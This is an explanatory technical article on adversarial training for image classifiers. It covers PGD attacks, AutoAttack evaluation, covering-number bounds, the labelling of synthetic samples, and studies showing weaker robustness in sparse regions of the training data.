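# Adversarial training with synthetic samples: filling sparse regions, covering the data with spheres, and the risk of wrong labels

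## What adversarial training is and why synthetic points are added to it

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to give the same answer when an input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. The model learns from copies of its training images, each altered in the most damaging way the training procedure can find. This protects the model mainly near those images, but many real inputs lie further away. Researchers therefore add synthetic samples, which are training points made by perturbing, mixing or generating data instead of collecting it from the world. An added point usually needs a label, but usually nobody has looked at the synthetic image and decided what it shows, so the label may be wrong.

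### An adversarial example

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The new picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

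An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it, although its true class stays the same. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a speed-limit sign, an error that could hurt someone.

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the loss. Each shift is negligible, but their effects add up. In a linear model with n input values and weights of average size m, shifting every value by ε in this way changes the output by εmn. This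 change grows with n, and GoogLeNet's input has about 150,000 values.

### What the attacker may do

A defence needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and which changes count. Without a limit on changes, an attacker could paste a gibbon into the picture, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. The usual threat model is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model under attack, including its weights. It also limits the size of the change to a perturbation radius ε, measured in some norm.

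A norm measures the size of a change to thousands of pixel values as a single number. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. (People also speak of L0, which counts how many values changed.) The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 values per image, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255, about 3% of the range, is a change with an L∞ size of 8/255 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value by half the range gives a size of 0.5 in both norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the limits for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, so the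 first change is within only the L∞ limit and the second is within only the L2 limit.

All the points within ε of an image form a ball around it. (Under L∞ this shape is a cube, but it is still called a ball.) Croce and colleagues rely on values of ε that the field chose so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. This is an assumption about the data, and adversarial training depends on it at every step.

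### The objective and one step of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the input. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance all those with an L∞ size of at most ε. L is the loss of a model with weights θ. The inner "max" gives the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. The symbol 𝔼, with D beneath it, averages that worst-case loss over the distribution D of inputs and labels. The outer "min" means finding weights that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without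 the "max". The "max" is useful because if the loss is small for the worst allowed change, it is small for every other allowed change too.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs towards a high loss in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

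Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and "sign" keeps only the direction of the gradient, up or down, for each pixel value. If a step leaves the ball around the original image, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also requires every value to stay within the valid range for a pixel.

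For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. With these settings, the attack can move a pixel value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD starts at a random point in that range, for example 117. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would reach 129, so the projection returns it to 128, and the seventh step ends there too. The attack changes all 3,072 values in the image at once and recomputes the gradient at every step, because the most harmful direction changes as the image changes.

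Then comes the learning. The procedure attacks each image in a small batch, and makes an ordinary weight update on the altered images with their original labels. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),\, y_i)$$

where N is the number of images in the batch, f is the model, δᵢ* is the change that the attack found for image i, and γ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated weights. It isn't obvious that this should work, since changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. For smooth functions Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the gradient at the worst point does lead downhill. Neural networks violate the theorem's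 assumptions, and Mądry and colleagues treat it as a guide more than a proof. The method is also expensive: with seven attack steps for every weight update, training takes roughly eight times the computation.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Researchers report two accuracies for a robust model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a stated attack alters each input within ε. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, but checking this is infeasible for a large network. A better attack might succeed where the stated one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

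Testing with PGD alone can make a model look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to the fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss. Multiplying a classifier's raw outputs by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it raises the classifier's confidence so much that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the attack fails and the model looks robust.

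Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become the usual test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the second is the same attack with a loss that does not flatten when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. The user has no settings to tune, which removes a common cause of accidentally weak attacks.

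The standard CIFAR-10 test is AutoAttack under L∞ with ε = 8/255. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), researchers still normally present new models with their clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. Of the 186 RobustBench models that Bunzel examined, 98 are listed under this test, more than under any other. Bunzel objects that the two numbers hide the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because they leave out how accurate a comparable network would have been without it.

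### Why the protection is local

The formula above averages over the whole distribution D. In practice nobody has D, so the procedure runs its attacks only around the images in the training set.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models the real images of a class as lying on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. An attacker can start from any point on this surface, so a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of it, a region shaped like a tube. Adversarial training works on balls of radius ε around the training points. Whether those balls fill the tube depends on how close together the training points are.

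Suppose, in one dimension, that a class occupies the interval from 0 to 10, with training points at 0, 2 and 10, and that ε is 1. The balls around these points cover −1 to 3 and 9 to 11. A test point at 6 also belongs to the class, but an attacker can move it anywhere between 5 and 7, a range from which training used no points.

The network may still get that stretch right, because networks generalise and some of their robustness does too. "Local" describes what training enforces and leaves open how far the protection extends. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, call the places it doesn't reach blind spots. A blind-spot image is a valid input that people recognise and the model classifies correctly, but it lies far from the training data, and an attacker can make the model misclassify it with a small change. Zhang, Chen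 and colleagues argue that for complex images no practical amount of data would remove all the blind spots. The number of balls needed to fill the tube can indeed be enormous.

The distance between classes, or class separation, limits how large ε can be. In the toy example, a radius of 4 would close the gap. But if a second class began at 13, the ball around 10 would reach 14, and training would push the model to put members of the second class in the first. Adding points at 4, 6 and 8 closes the same gap with ε still at 1, provided that their class is known.

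### Three ways to add points

No single algorithm does all of this, and the work has no common name. It consists of separate lines of research, each with its own aims and vocabulary. They differ mainly in their methods for choosing where to add synthetic points.

One approach is to choose training points that cover the data. Chen and Selvan (2024), in *Is Adversarial Training with Compressed Datasets Effective?*, define a finite covering of a dataset, with radius η, as a finite set of points such that every data point lies within η of at least one of them. For example, if the data sit at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, the points 1 and 3 cover them with radius 1. If an attacker can move an input by ε = 0.5, training on 1 and 3 with the larger radius ε + η = 1.5 covers every position the attacker can reach from the five original points. Balls of this larger radius around points of different classes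 must not overlap, so the distance between classes limits the radius here too. Chen and Selvan wanted a smaller training set, and they select the cover from existing points. By the same geometry, a new point would help wherever real inputs fall outside every ball.

Other researchers generate points in sparse regions, where training points are few. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, object that common defences push the decision boundary (the border between the model's classes) away only within ε of labelled points. They scatter new points much more widely by adding random noise to each training image. The noise has a standard deviation three times the average distance between two training images, so most of the results are unrecognizable. *LiBaGS* (Moturu and Goldenberg, 2026), a method for ordinary training without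 an attacker, instead fills thin patches within the data. It picks synthetic samples near the decision boundary where real data are thin, and also scores each candidate on whether it is still realistic. "Sparse" can therefore mean either the empty space around the data or thin patches within it, and a method that fills the first may do little for the second.

The least targeted way to add synthetic points is to generate them in bulk. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) train a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training images, on the original training set alone. They then add its output to the data for adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, this adds new images of cats and trucks without collecting more photographs. The method doesn't steer samples towards the gaps in the data, but the hope is that with enough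 samples, many will land there.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label a synthetic point is to copy the label of the real point it was made from. Plain adversarial training does this, so the altered panda keeps the label "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a labelling rule that "copies labels from nearby points", used in place of a human who would look at each new image. A synthetic point made from two real points can combine both labels. For example, a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture is usually labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

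A generated image may have no original image from which to copy a label. Some generators accept an instruction, such as a class or a line of text, and *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) describes how changing the text can add objects and backgrounds that the collected data lack. The instruction can also serve as a conditional label. For example, an image generated from the instruction "horse" is labeled "horse" in the training set, even if it looks more like a deer.

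A pseudo-label is the class that another trained model predicts for the finished image. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses a standard classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to label each generated image. That classifier would probably recognize the deer. But it is not robust to adversarial attacks, which is the weakness adversarial training is meant to fix, and its mistakes become wrong labels in the new training set.

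Paknezhad and colleagues give their noise points no label and only require that the model's output change slowly around them. This makes sense for points so far from any real image that no class would be correct. Most methods do assign a label, which becomes less certain the further the point lies from real data.

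## Mathematical results: how many spheres or added points robustness needs

For simple shapes, mathematicians can calculate how many training points would leave no gaps in a model's protection. The number grows very quickly with the number of dimensions in which the data varies. But these calculations assume worst-case behaviour between training points, and theorems from 2026 give much smaller numbers by restricting the model.

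### Surfaces, tubes and covers

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a k-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside an input space with a larger number of dimensions, d (3,072 for CIFAR-10). For a class such as trucks, k is the number of independent ways a picture can vary and still show a truck. In their model, every point on a surface belongs to its class with certainty, and the surfaces of different classes don't touch.

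A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of radius ε around the surface. This tube has all d dimensions even if the surface has fewer, because an attacker can push a picture in any direction.

The decision axis is the set of points that are equally far from their two nearest classes. It is the best possible boundary between the classes because it stays as far from each of them as it can. The shortest distance between the data and the decision axis is called the reach, and it equals half the class separation. If ε is smaller than the reach, the tubes don't overlap and a perfectly robust classifier exists.

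The decision axis depends on the norm. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's example of two concentric spheres, the L2 axis is the sphere halfway between them. The L∞ axis comes much closer to the inner sphere, at an L2 distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A boundary that is ideal against L∞ attacks can therefore be weak against L2 attacks.

The last ingredient is the δ-cover. This is Chen and Selvan's finite covering with the radius δ in place of η, applied to whole surfaces instead of a finite dataset. (In the training formula, δ stood for a change to an image. Here it is a distance.)

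### How dense the cover must be

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two ways of extending labels from the training points to the space around them. Ball-based training, their idealised version of adversarial training, guarantees the right label only inside a ball around each training point, with the reach as the radius. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point.

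Write r for the reach, and suppose the training points form a δ-cover. An attacked input lies within ε of its own surface, and the nearest point on that surface lies within δ of a training point. So the input is at most ε + δ from a training point of the right class. Ball-based training is sure to classify it correctly if that distance is at most r, which gives the condition

$$\delta \le r-\epsilon.$$

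For nearest neighbour, the right training point only has to be closer than every wrong one. The surfaces are at least 2r apart, and the attack has moved the input at most ε towards another class, so every wrong training point is still at least 2r − ε away. It is enough that ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, or

$$\delta \le 2(r-\epsilon).$$

Nearest neighbour therefore tolerates gaps twice as large. This matters more in higher dimensions, because the number of points in a cover grows like 1/δᵏ. Halving δ doubles the number of points on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

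These conditions are sufficient for surfaces of any shape, and some shapes need fewer points. To prove that the difference between the two methods is real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out exact conditions for two flat, parallel plates that lie 2 apart, so that the reach is 1. The most dangerous attack moves an input straight off its plate, at right angles to the direction of the nearest training point. By Pythagoras, the input ends up √(ε² + δ²) from that point. Ball-based training then needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²), and nearest neighbour needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε). Ball-based training needs more points by a factor of

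$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon}}\right)^{k} \ge 2^{k/2},$$

where the inequality holds because ε is at most 1.

### A worked example with two plates

Suppose each plate has sides of length 10 and ε is 0.5. Ball-based training needs δ to be at most √0.75, about 0.87. For nearest neighbour, δ can be as large as √2, about 1.41.

A simple way to build a cover is to cut each plate into equal cubes (squares, if k is 2) and put a training point in the middle of each. The corners of a cube with side s are √k·s/2 from its centre, so s can be at most 2δ/√k. The number of points per plate is then

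$$\left(\frac{10\sqrt{k}}{2\delta}\right)^{k}.$$

For two-dimensional plates, this gives about 67 points for ball-based training and 25 for nearest neighbour. A real grid needs a whole number of rows, so the 67 would become nine rows of nine. For ten-dimensional plates, it gives 4.1 × 10¹² and 3.1 × 10¹⁰. Nearest neighbour needs about 130 times fewer points, but 31 billion is still impractically many compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

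The input dimension d doesn't appear in the formula, so a ten-dimensional plate needs the same number of points in a space of 11 dimensions as in one of 3,072. This is true only because the balls' radius of 1 is larger than the attack size, ε = 0.5.

### Balls the size of the attack

Ordinary adversarial training can't use the reach as its radius, because nobody knows the reach of real data. It uses balls of radius ε, and then d matters a great deal. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that N balls of radius ε fill at most the following share of the tube:

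$$\frac{N\,\epsilon^{k}}{V}\cdot\frac{b_{d}}{b_{d-k}}$$

V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface (its area, if k is 2), and b with a subscript is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that number of dimensions. For k = 2 the expression simplifies to 2πε²N/(dV). With the 67 points on the two-dimensional plate above, the balls fill at most 35% of the tube in 3 dimensions and at most 0.034% in 3,072 dimensions.

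This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. For the same reason, most of the tube's volume lies almost the full distance ε from the plate. A ball of radius ε extends that far from the plate only directly above its centre, so it covers almost none of the volume to the side.

If the balls and the tube both have radius ε, no finite number of training points on the plate can cover the tube, because a point at distance ε straight above the plate is within ε of only the point directly beneath it. A finite cover therefore needs many training points off the plate. For a two-dimensional plate with sides of 10 in a 3,072-dimensional space, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that covering the tube of radius 1 takes at least 48,900 balls of radius 1, while about 50 are enough to cover the plate itself.

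This gives a mathematical reason for adding synthetic points away from the data. Cameras don't produce pictures that lie off the surface of real pictures, so someone has to create these pictures and choose their labels.

### Larger spheres and wrong labels

Larger covering spheres reduce the number of points needed. On the plates, balls of radius R cover a tube of radius ε if δ is at most √(R² − ε²). With ε still at 0.5, each plate needs the following numbers of points.

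| Method | Largest δ | Points, k = 2 | Points, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls of radius 0.6 | 0.33 | 455 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Balls of radius 0.75 | 0.56 | 160 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Balls of radius 1 | 0.87 | 67 | 4.1 × 10¹² |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.41 | 25 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |

In ten dimensions, increasing the radius from 0.6 to 1 cuts the number of points by a factor of nearly 15,000. A radius of 1 is half the class separation, and beyond it some labels become wrong.

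With a radius of 1.2, a ball centred on the lower plate covers a point 1.1 above that plate and gives it the lower plate's label, even though the upper plate is closer. A ball centred directly opposite on the upper plate gives the same point the other label. Balls with a radius above 1.5 mislabel positions that an attacker with ε = 0.5 can reach from the upper plate, and those with a radius above 2 also mislabel genuine members of the other class.

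*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) gives an upper limit on the radius for any finite training set. If the radius is more than half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, the balls around those points overlap, and no function can label both balls correctly. At exactly half, no continuous function can, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

Even below this limit, larger spheres require a more complex boundary, because it has to fit into a narrower space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two concentric circles and a ReLU network, a common type of neural network whose boundary consists of straight pieces. For circles with radii of 1 and 3, their formula gives a minimum of three straight pieces to separate the circles, four to keep the boundary 0.5 away from both, and 23 to keep it 0.99 away.

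Kim and colleagues find a similar pattern for networks that must fit a ball around every training point. Fitting very small balls takes hardly more parameters than fitting the points alone. For larger balls, they construct data sets that require a wide first layer. With more than 3,072 training points in 3,072 dimensions, that layer can need at least 768 units for balls at half the maximum radius and almost 3,072 for balls close to the maximum.

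The class separation has to be estimated, and Casares and Martin-Delgado (2020) point out in *A quantum active learning algorithm for sampling against adversarial attacks* that the guarantee of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell depends on it. Overestimating the separation voids the guarantee, while underestimating it requires more points than necessary. In the ten-dimensional example, using a radius of 0.75 when 1 would have been safe multiplies the number of points by about 80.

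The smallest distance between classes in a finite training set can't be less than the true minimum, so any error in this estimate is an overestimate, which is the dangerous kind. Casares and Martin-Delgado propose a quantum algorithm that looks for new points likely to shrink the estimate. Someone still has to label those points, which are the ones closest to another class.

### How many added points force a margin

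Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, set a more modest goal than covering a tube. They want a positive margin, where the margin is the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest original training point. Without added points, a classifier can fit the training data perfectly and still have a boundary that passes through one of the points. They ask how many added labelled points are needed to guarantee a positive margin for every classifier of a certain kind that fits both the original and added points.

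The analysis starts with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. In d dimensions, fewer than d + 1 added points can never guarantee a positive margin. With exactly d + 1 points in the right places, every linear classifier that fits the data has the best possible margin. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is only 3,073 points. However, placing the points as the proof does requires already knowing the best boundary, which makes the points unnecessary.

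Practical methods instead create new points by perturbing the original ones. If the perturbations have a limited size, some data sets need at least as many added points as original points for robustness. The proof places the points of one class on a parabola, so far apart that the tangent at each point does not touch the perturbed copies of the others. If any point has no perturbed copies, the tangent at that point separates the classes with a margin of zero.

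Random noise is far less efficient. Suppose that each added point is a training point moved a distance r in a random direction. Rajput and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, N such points guarantee a margin of no more than

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/p)}{d}}.$$

With d = 3,072 and p = 1%, a million added points guarantee at most 11% of r. For the bound to allow half of r, N would have to be roughly 10¹⁶⁵. Nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to the one that leads straight to the boundary, so random noise rarely moves a point in the direction an attacker would choose.

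Because a random step barely approaches the boundary, the noise size r can be many times the best possible margin before the added points cross to the wrong side. If r is chosen well, the number of points needed to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best margin falls from exponential to about nd², where n is the number of original points.

If a flat boundary could separate the classes of a data set as large as CIFAR-10, the theorem would require about 470 billion added points. With noise seven times as long as the best margin, these points would guarantee at least an eighth of that margin. Tightly clustered data needs fewer added points, because perturbing only the points of a cover is enough.

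Noise vectors can still be too long. For two training points, one from each class, Rajput and colleagues show that once the noise length r passes about 15√d times the best margin, almost certainly no flat boundary can separate the two sets of noisy points. Well below that length, a solid sphere with a radius of more than half the class separation already contains wrongly labelled points, but a moderate number of random points on its surface will usually miss them all.

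The results extend to some curved boundaries. Rajput and colleagues call a classifier "respectful" if, whenever several points of one class fit into a small ball of a stated radius, it assigns that class to everything between them. Linear classifiers are always respectful, and nearest-neighbour classifiers are if the ball is small enough. For respectful classifiers and bounded perturbations, some data sets need about d + 1 added points for every original point. This is the smallest number of points that can enclose a training point in d dimensions, as the corners of a triangle do in two. At that rate, CIFAR-10 would need about 154 million added points.

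The bounds may not apply to neural networks. Rajput and colleagues cite experiments in which networks often gave the same answer all along a straight line between two images of one class, but no theorem guarantees this. The bounds also don't cover adversarial training itself, which chooses its points based on the current model. Rajput and colleagues list that case as an open problem.

### Smaller numbers from 2026

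The covering bounds are so large because they allow the classifier any behaviour wherever no training point constrains it. Learning theory usually restricts the classifier to a family and measures the family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in the family can fit however the points are labelled. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. The number of samples needed is proportional to the VC dimension in ordinary learning, but the known bounds for robust learning were still exponential in it when *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) reviewed them.

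Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, closed this gap by proving that if the family of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one, the number of samples needed is proportional to the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and also removed the extra logarithmic factors from Montasser's bound for families that contain no perfectly robust classifier.

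Both methods robustly train many models, each on a random part of the data, and take a majority vote of their predictions. Montasser describes cases where a single robustly trained model keeps failing on a fixed share of inputs however much data it gets, because some allowed change to each of those inputs causes an error. But models trained on different samples tend to fail on different changes, so most of them are right for any particular change.

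A flat boundary halfway between the plates is perfectly robust, and in 3,072 dimensions the family of flat boundaries has a VC dimension of 3,073. For a robust error rate of 1%, the theorem requires about 3,073/0.01, or 300,000, samples, times a constant, compared with trillions in the ball-based count for ten-dimensional plates.

Both numbers are correct. The small one applies when we know in advance that a flat boundary will work and we allow errors on 1% of inputs, while the large one applies when the learner has no information beyond its balls and must be correct everywhere.

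The new theorems do not show that robustness is easy to achieve for neural networks. A large network can have a very large VC dimension; the upper bound that Kim and colleagues use grows with the square of the number of parameters. The vote may also need many models. Montasser proves that, for some families of classifiers, methods that use robust training as a black box need a number of training runs that is exponential in the VC dimension. Each run must find the classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error on its sample, which adversarial training with PGD only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave the question of whether voting helps real networks to future work.

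The gap between classes is another assumption that may fail. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, let the classes touch, so that some inputs are truly ambiguous. They compare the errors of the best learner under attack with those of an ideal classifier that faces no attacker. If the probability of each class changes equally smoothly in all directions, the extra error in the hardest case is of the order

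$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+\psi(\epsilon),$$

where n is the number of samples, β measures how smoothly the class probability changes, and α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are. More data shrinks only the first term, and slowly. With α = β = 1 and d = 10, halving it takes 64 times as many samples. The other term, which in this case is proportional to ε, would remain even if the learner knew the distribution perfectly.

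That remainder comes from places where the more likely class changes over a short distance. A classifier that keeps the same prediction across such a change makes errors there even without an attack, while one that changes its prediction allows an attacker to push nearby inputs across the boundary. Adding correctly labelled synthetic points doesn't remove this trade-off.

### What the proofs leave out

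A trained network doesn't behave arbitrarily between its training balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two-dimensional plates with sides of 20, again 2 apart, using 450 training points whose balls of radius 1 just covered the plates. They adversarially trained small networks with ε = 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and became easier as the surrounding space gained dimensions. Using 1,682 or 6,498 points helped, especially when there were few extra dimensions. With only 450 points, a nearest-neighbour classifier resisted every attack they tried.

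This supports the theory, but the networks also did far better than the theory guarantees. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), reports an average accuracy of 87% across attack sizes for ordinary adversarial training with 500 extra dimensions. The paper's own method, which replaces each ball with the region closest to its training point, reached 92%. In 502 dimensions the training balls fill less than 1% of the tube. The test points were also at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 away from the nearest training points, so any attack that moved them straight off the plate took them outside every ball. The networks must have learned most of their robustness at those points by generalising.

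Networks seem to generalise on real images too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable guarantees, reports that Prach and Lampert measured how certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the amount of training data. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed attack can change the answer. Each doubling of the training set added about 5%. The returns diminish slowly, but a learner that had to cover a surface of ten or more dimensions would gain almost nothing from one doubling.

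Nobody can check the conditions of the covering theorems for real images, because the surfaces are unknown. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, and they treat this as a lower bound. If k is 20, the plate example requires 1.7 × 10²⁸ points with ball-based training. Switching to nearest neighbour would divide that number by about 18,000, but if the true k were 23, the extra points needed would more than cancel this reduction.

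Networks can also generalise badly between training points. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 dimensions, out of 3,072 in the input space, and includes images that look like pure noise to a person. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the 20 or so of real images.

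## Studies of trained models: weaker robustness where training data is sparse

Zhang and colleagues studied where real networks lose robustness, which the covering theorems can't show. They attacked adversarially trained networks and found that, on every dataset they tried, the attacks succeeded more often on test images far from the training data. It is much less clear that the distance causes the failures.

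### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to how unusual an image is. If a truck moves three pixels to the left, a large share of the pixel values change, although the picture is as typical as before. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared features, the numbers that a network computes in one of its later layers before it chooses a class. They defined the distance from a test image x to the training set as

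$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where h(x) is the list of features and x₁ to xₖ are the k training images with the closest features. They used k = 5, so D is the average distance to the five nearest training images.

The tests covered MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. For each image, an attack by Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that fooled the network. The attack counted as a success if that change was within the ε used in training, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The tests used only images that the network classified correctly, so the results don't simply reflect ordinary mistakes on unusual images.

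Zhang and colleagues grouped test images by their distance from the training data and found that attacks tended to succeed more often on the more distant groups. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images lay close to the training data and resisted attack, while on CIFAR-10 robustness declined steadily with distance. The same pattern appeared on German traffic signs, and it held whether the features used to measure distance came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

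It also held on CIFAR-10 when they raised k to 10, 100 and 1,000. They took this as a sign that the measure is reliable, but it also makes the measure harder to interpret. A class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, so the nearest 1,000 are no longer a small neighbourhood. At that setting, D measures roughly how typical an image is of its class. An image can score badly because few training images resemble it, or because it shows a blurry cat that looks somewhat like a dog.

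Comparisons between whole datasets are also largely inconclusive. Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of correctly classified images for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10. The datasets rank in the same order by estimated mismatch between training and test data, but the average distance, after scaling, is slightly larger for Fashion-MNIST (0.42) than for MNIST (0.40). The attacker was also allowed to make changes three times as large on MNIST as on Fashion-MNIST.

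### Small changes in contrast and brightness

Zhang and colleagues got their most striking result by replacing each test image x with αx + β, where pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the image. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, white stays white and black becomes a very dark grey, 10% of the way to white. The digits are still easy to read.

They applied the same edit to images for two certified defences, one by Wong and Kolter and the other by Sinha and colleagues. Both train a network together with a mathematical guarantee about attacks. The table gives the results for α = 0.9 and β = 0.05. Lower contrast makes any fixed change relatively larger, so the figures after the edit count only attacks within 90% of the usual limit.

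| Training method | Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 98.2%, 98.5% | 9.7%, 82.5% |
| Adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST | 86.1%, 86.2% | 6.4%, 56.0% |
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | 97.5%, 97.4% | 2.2%, 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST | 79.1%, 79.2% | 6.9%, 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST | 98.7%, 98.4% | 12.2%, 45.6% |
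| Sinha and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 88.5%, 87.8% | 31.4%, 62.9% |

The rows use different attack limits, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But in every row, accuracy barely changes while attack success rises steeply. A stronger edit (α = 0.7, β = 0.15) left the adversarially trained MNIST network 98.1% accurate, but attacks succeeded on 99.95% of the images it classified correctly. The certified methods do no better because they optimise their guarantees on the training images, which don't include the edited images.

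Zhang and colleagues concluded that the edit moves images into blind spots. But their distance measure, D, gave such similar values for original and edited images that they could not use it to detect the edit. If the edited images are fragile because they lie far from the training data, D measures the wrong kind of distance.

A much simpler number fits the results better, namely the brightest value an attacker can give the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, a normal MNIST background is 0, and training with ε = 0.3 exposes the network to backgrounds of up to 0.3. If an edit raises the background to 0.1, the attacker can reach 0.4. Sorting all 13 MNIST results for the adversarially trained network by this number also sorts them by attack success. Attacks succeed 9.7% of the time at 0.30, 52% at 0.34, 82% at 0.36, about 94% at 0.40 and 99.6% at 0.50. The Fashion-MNIST results and those for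 Wong and Kolter's networks follow almost the same pattern.

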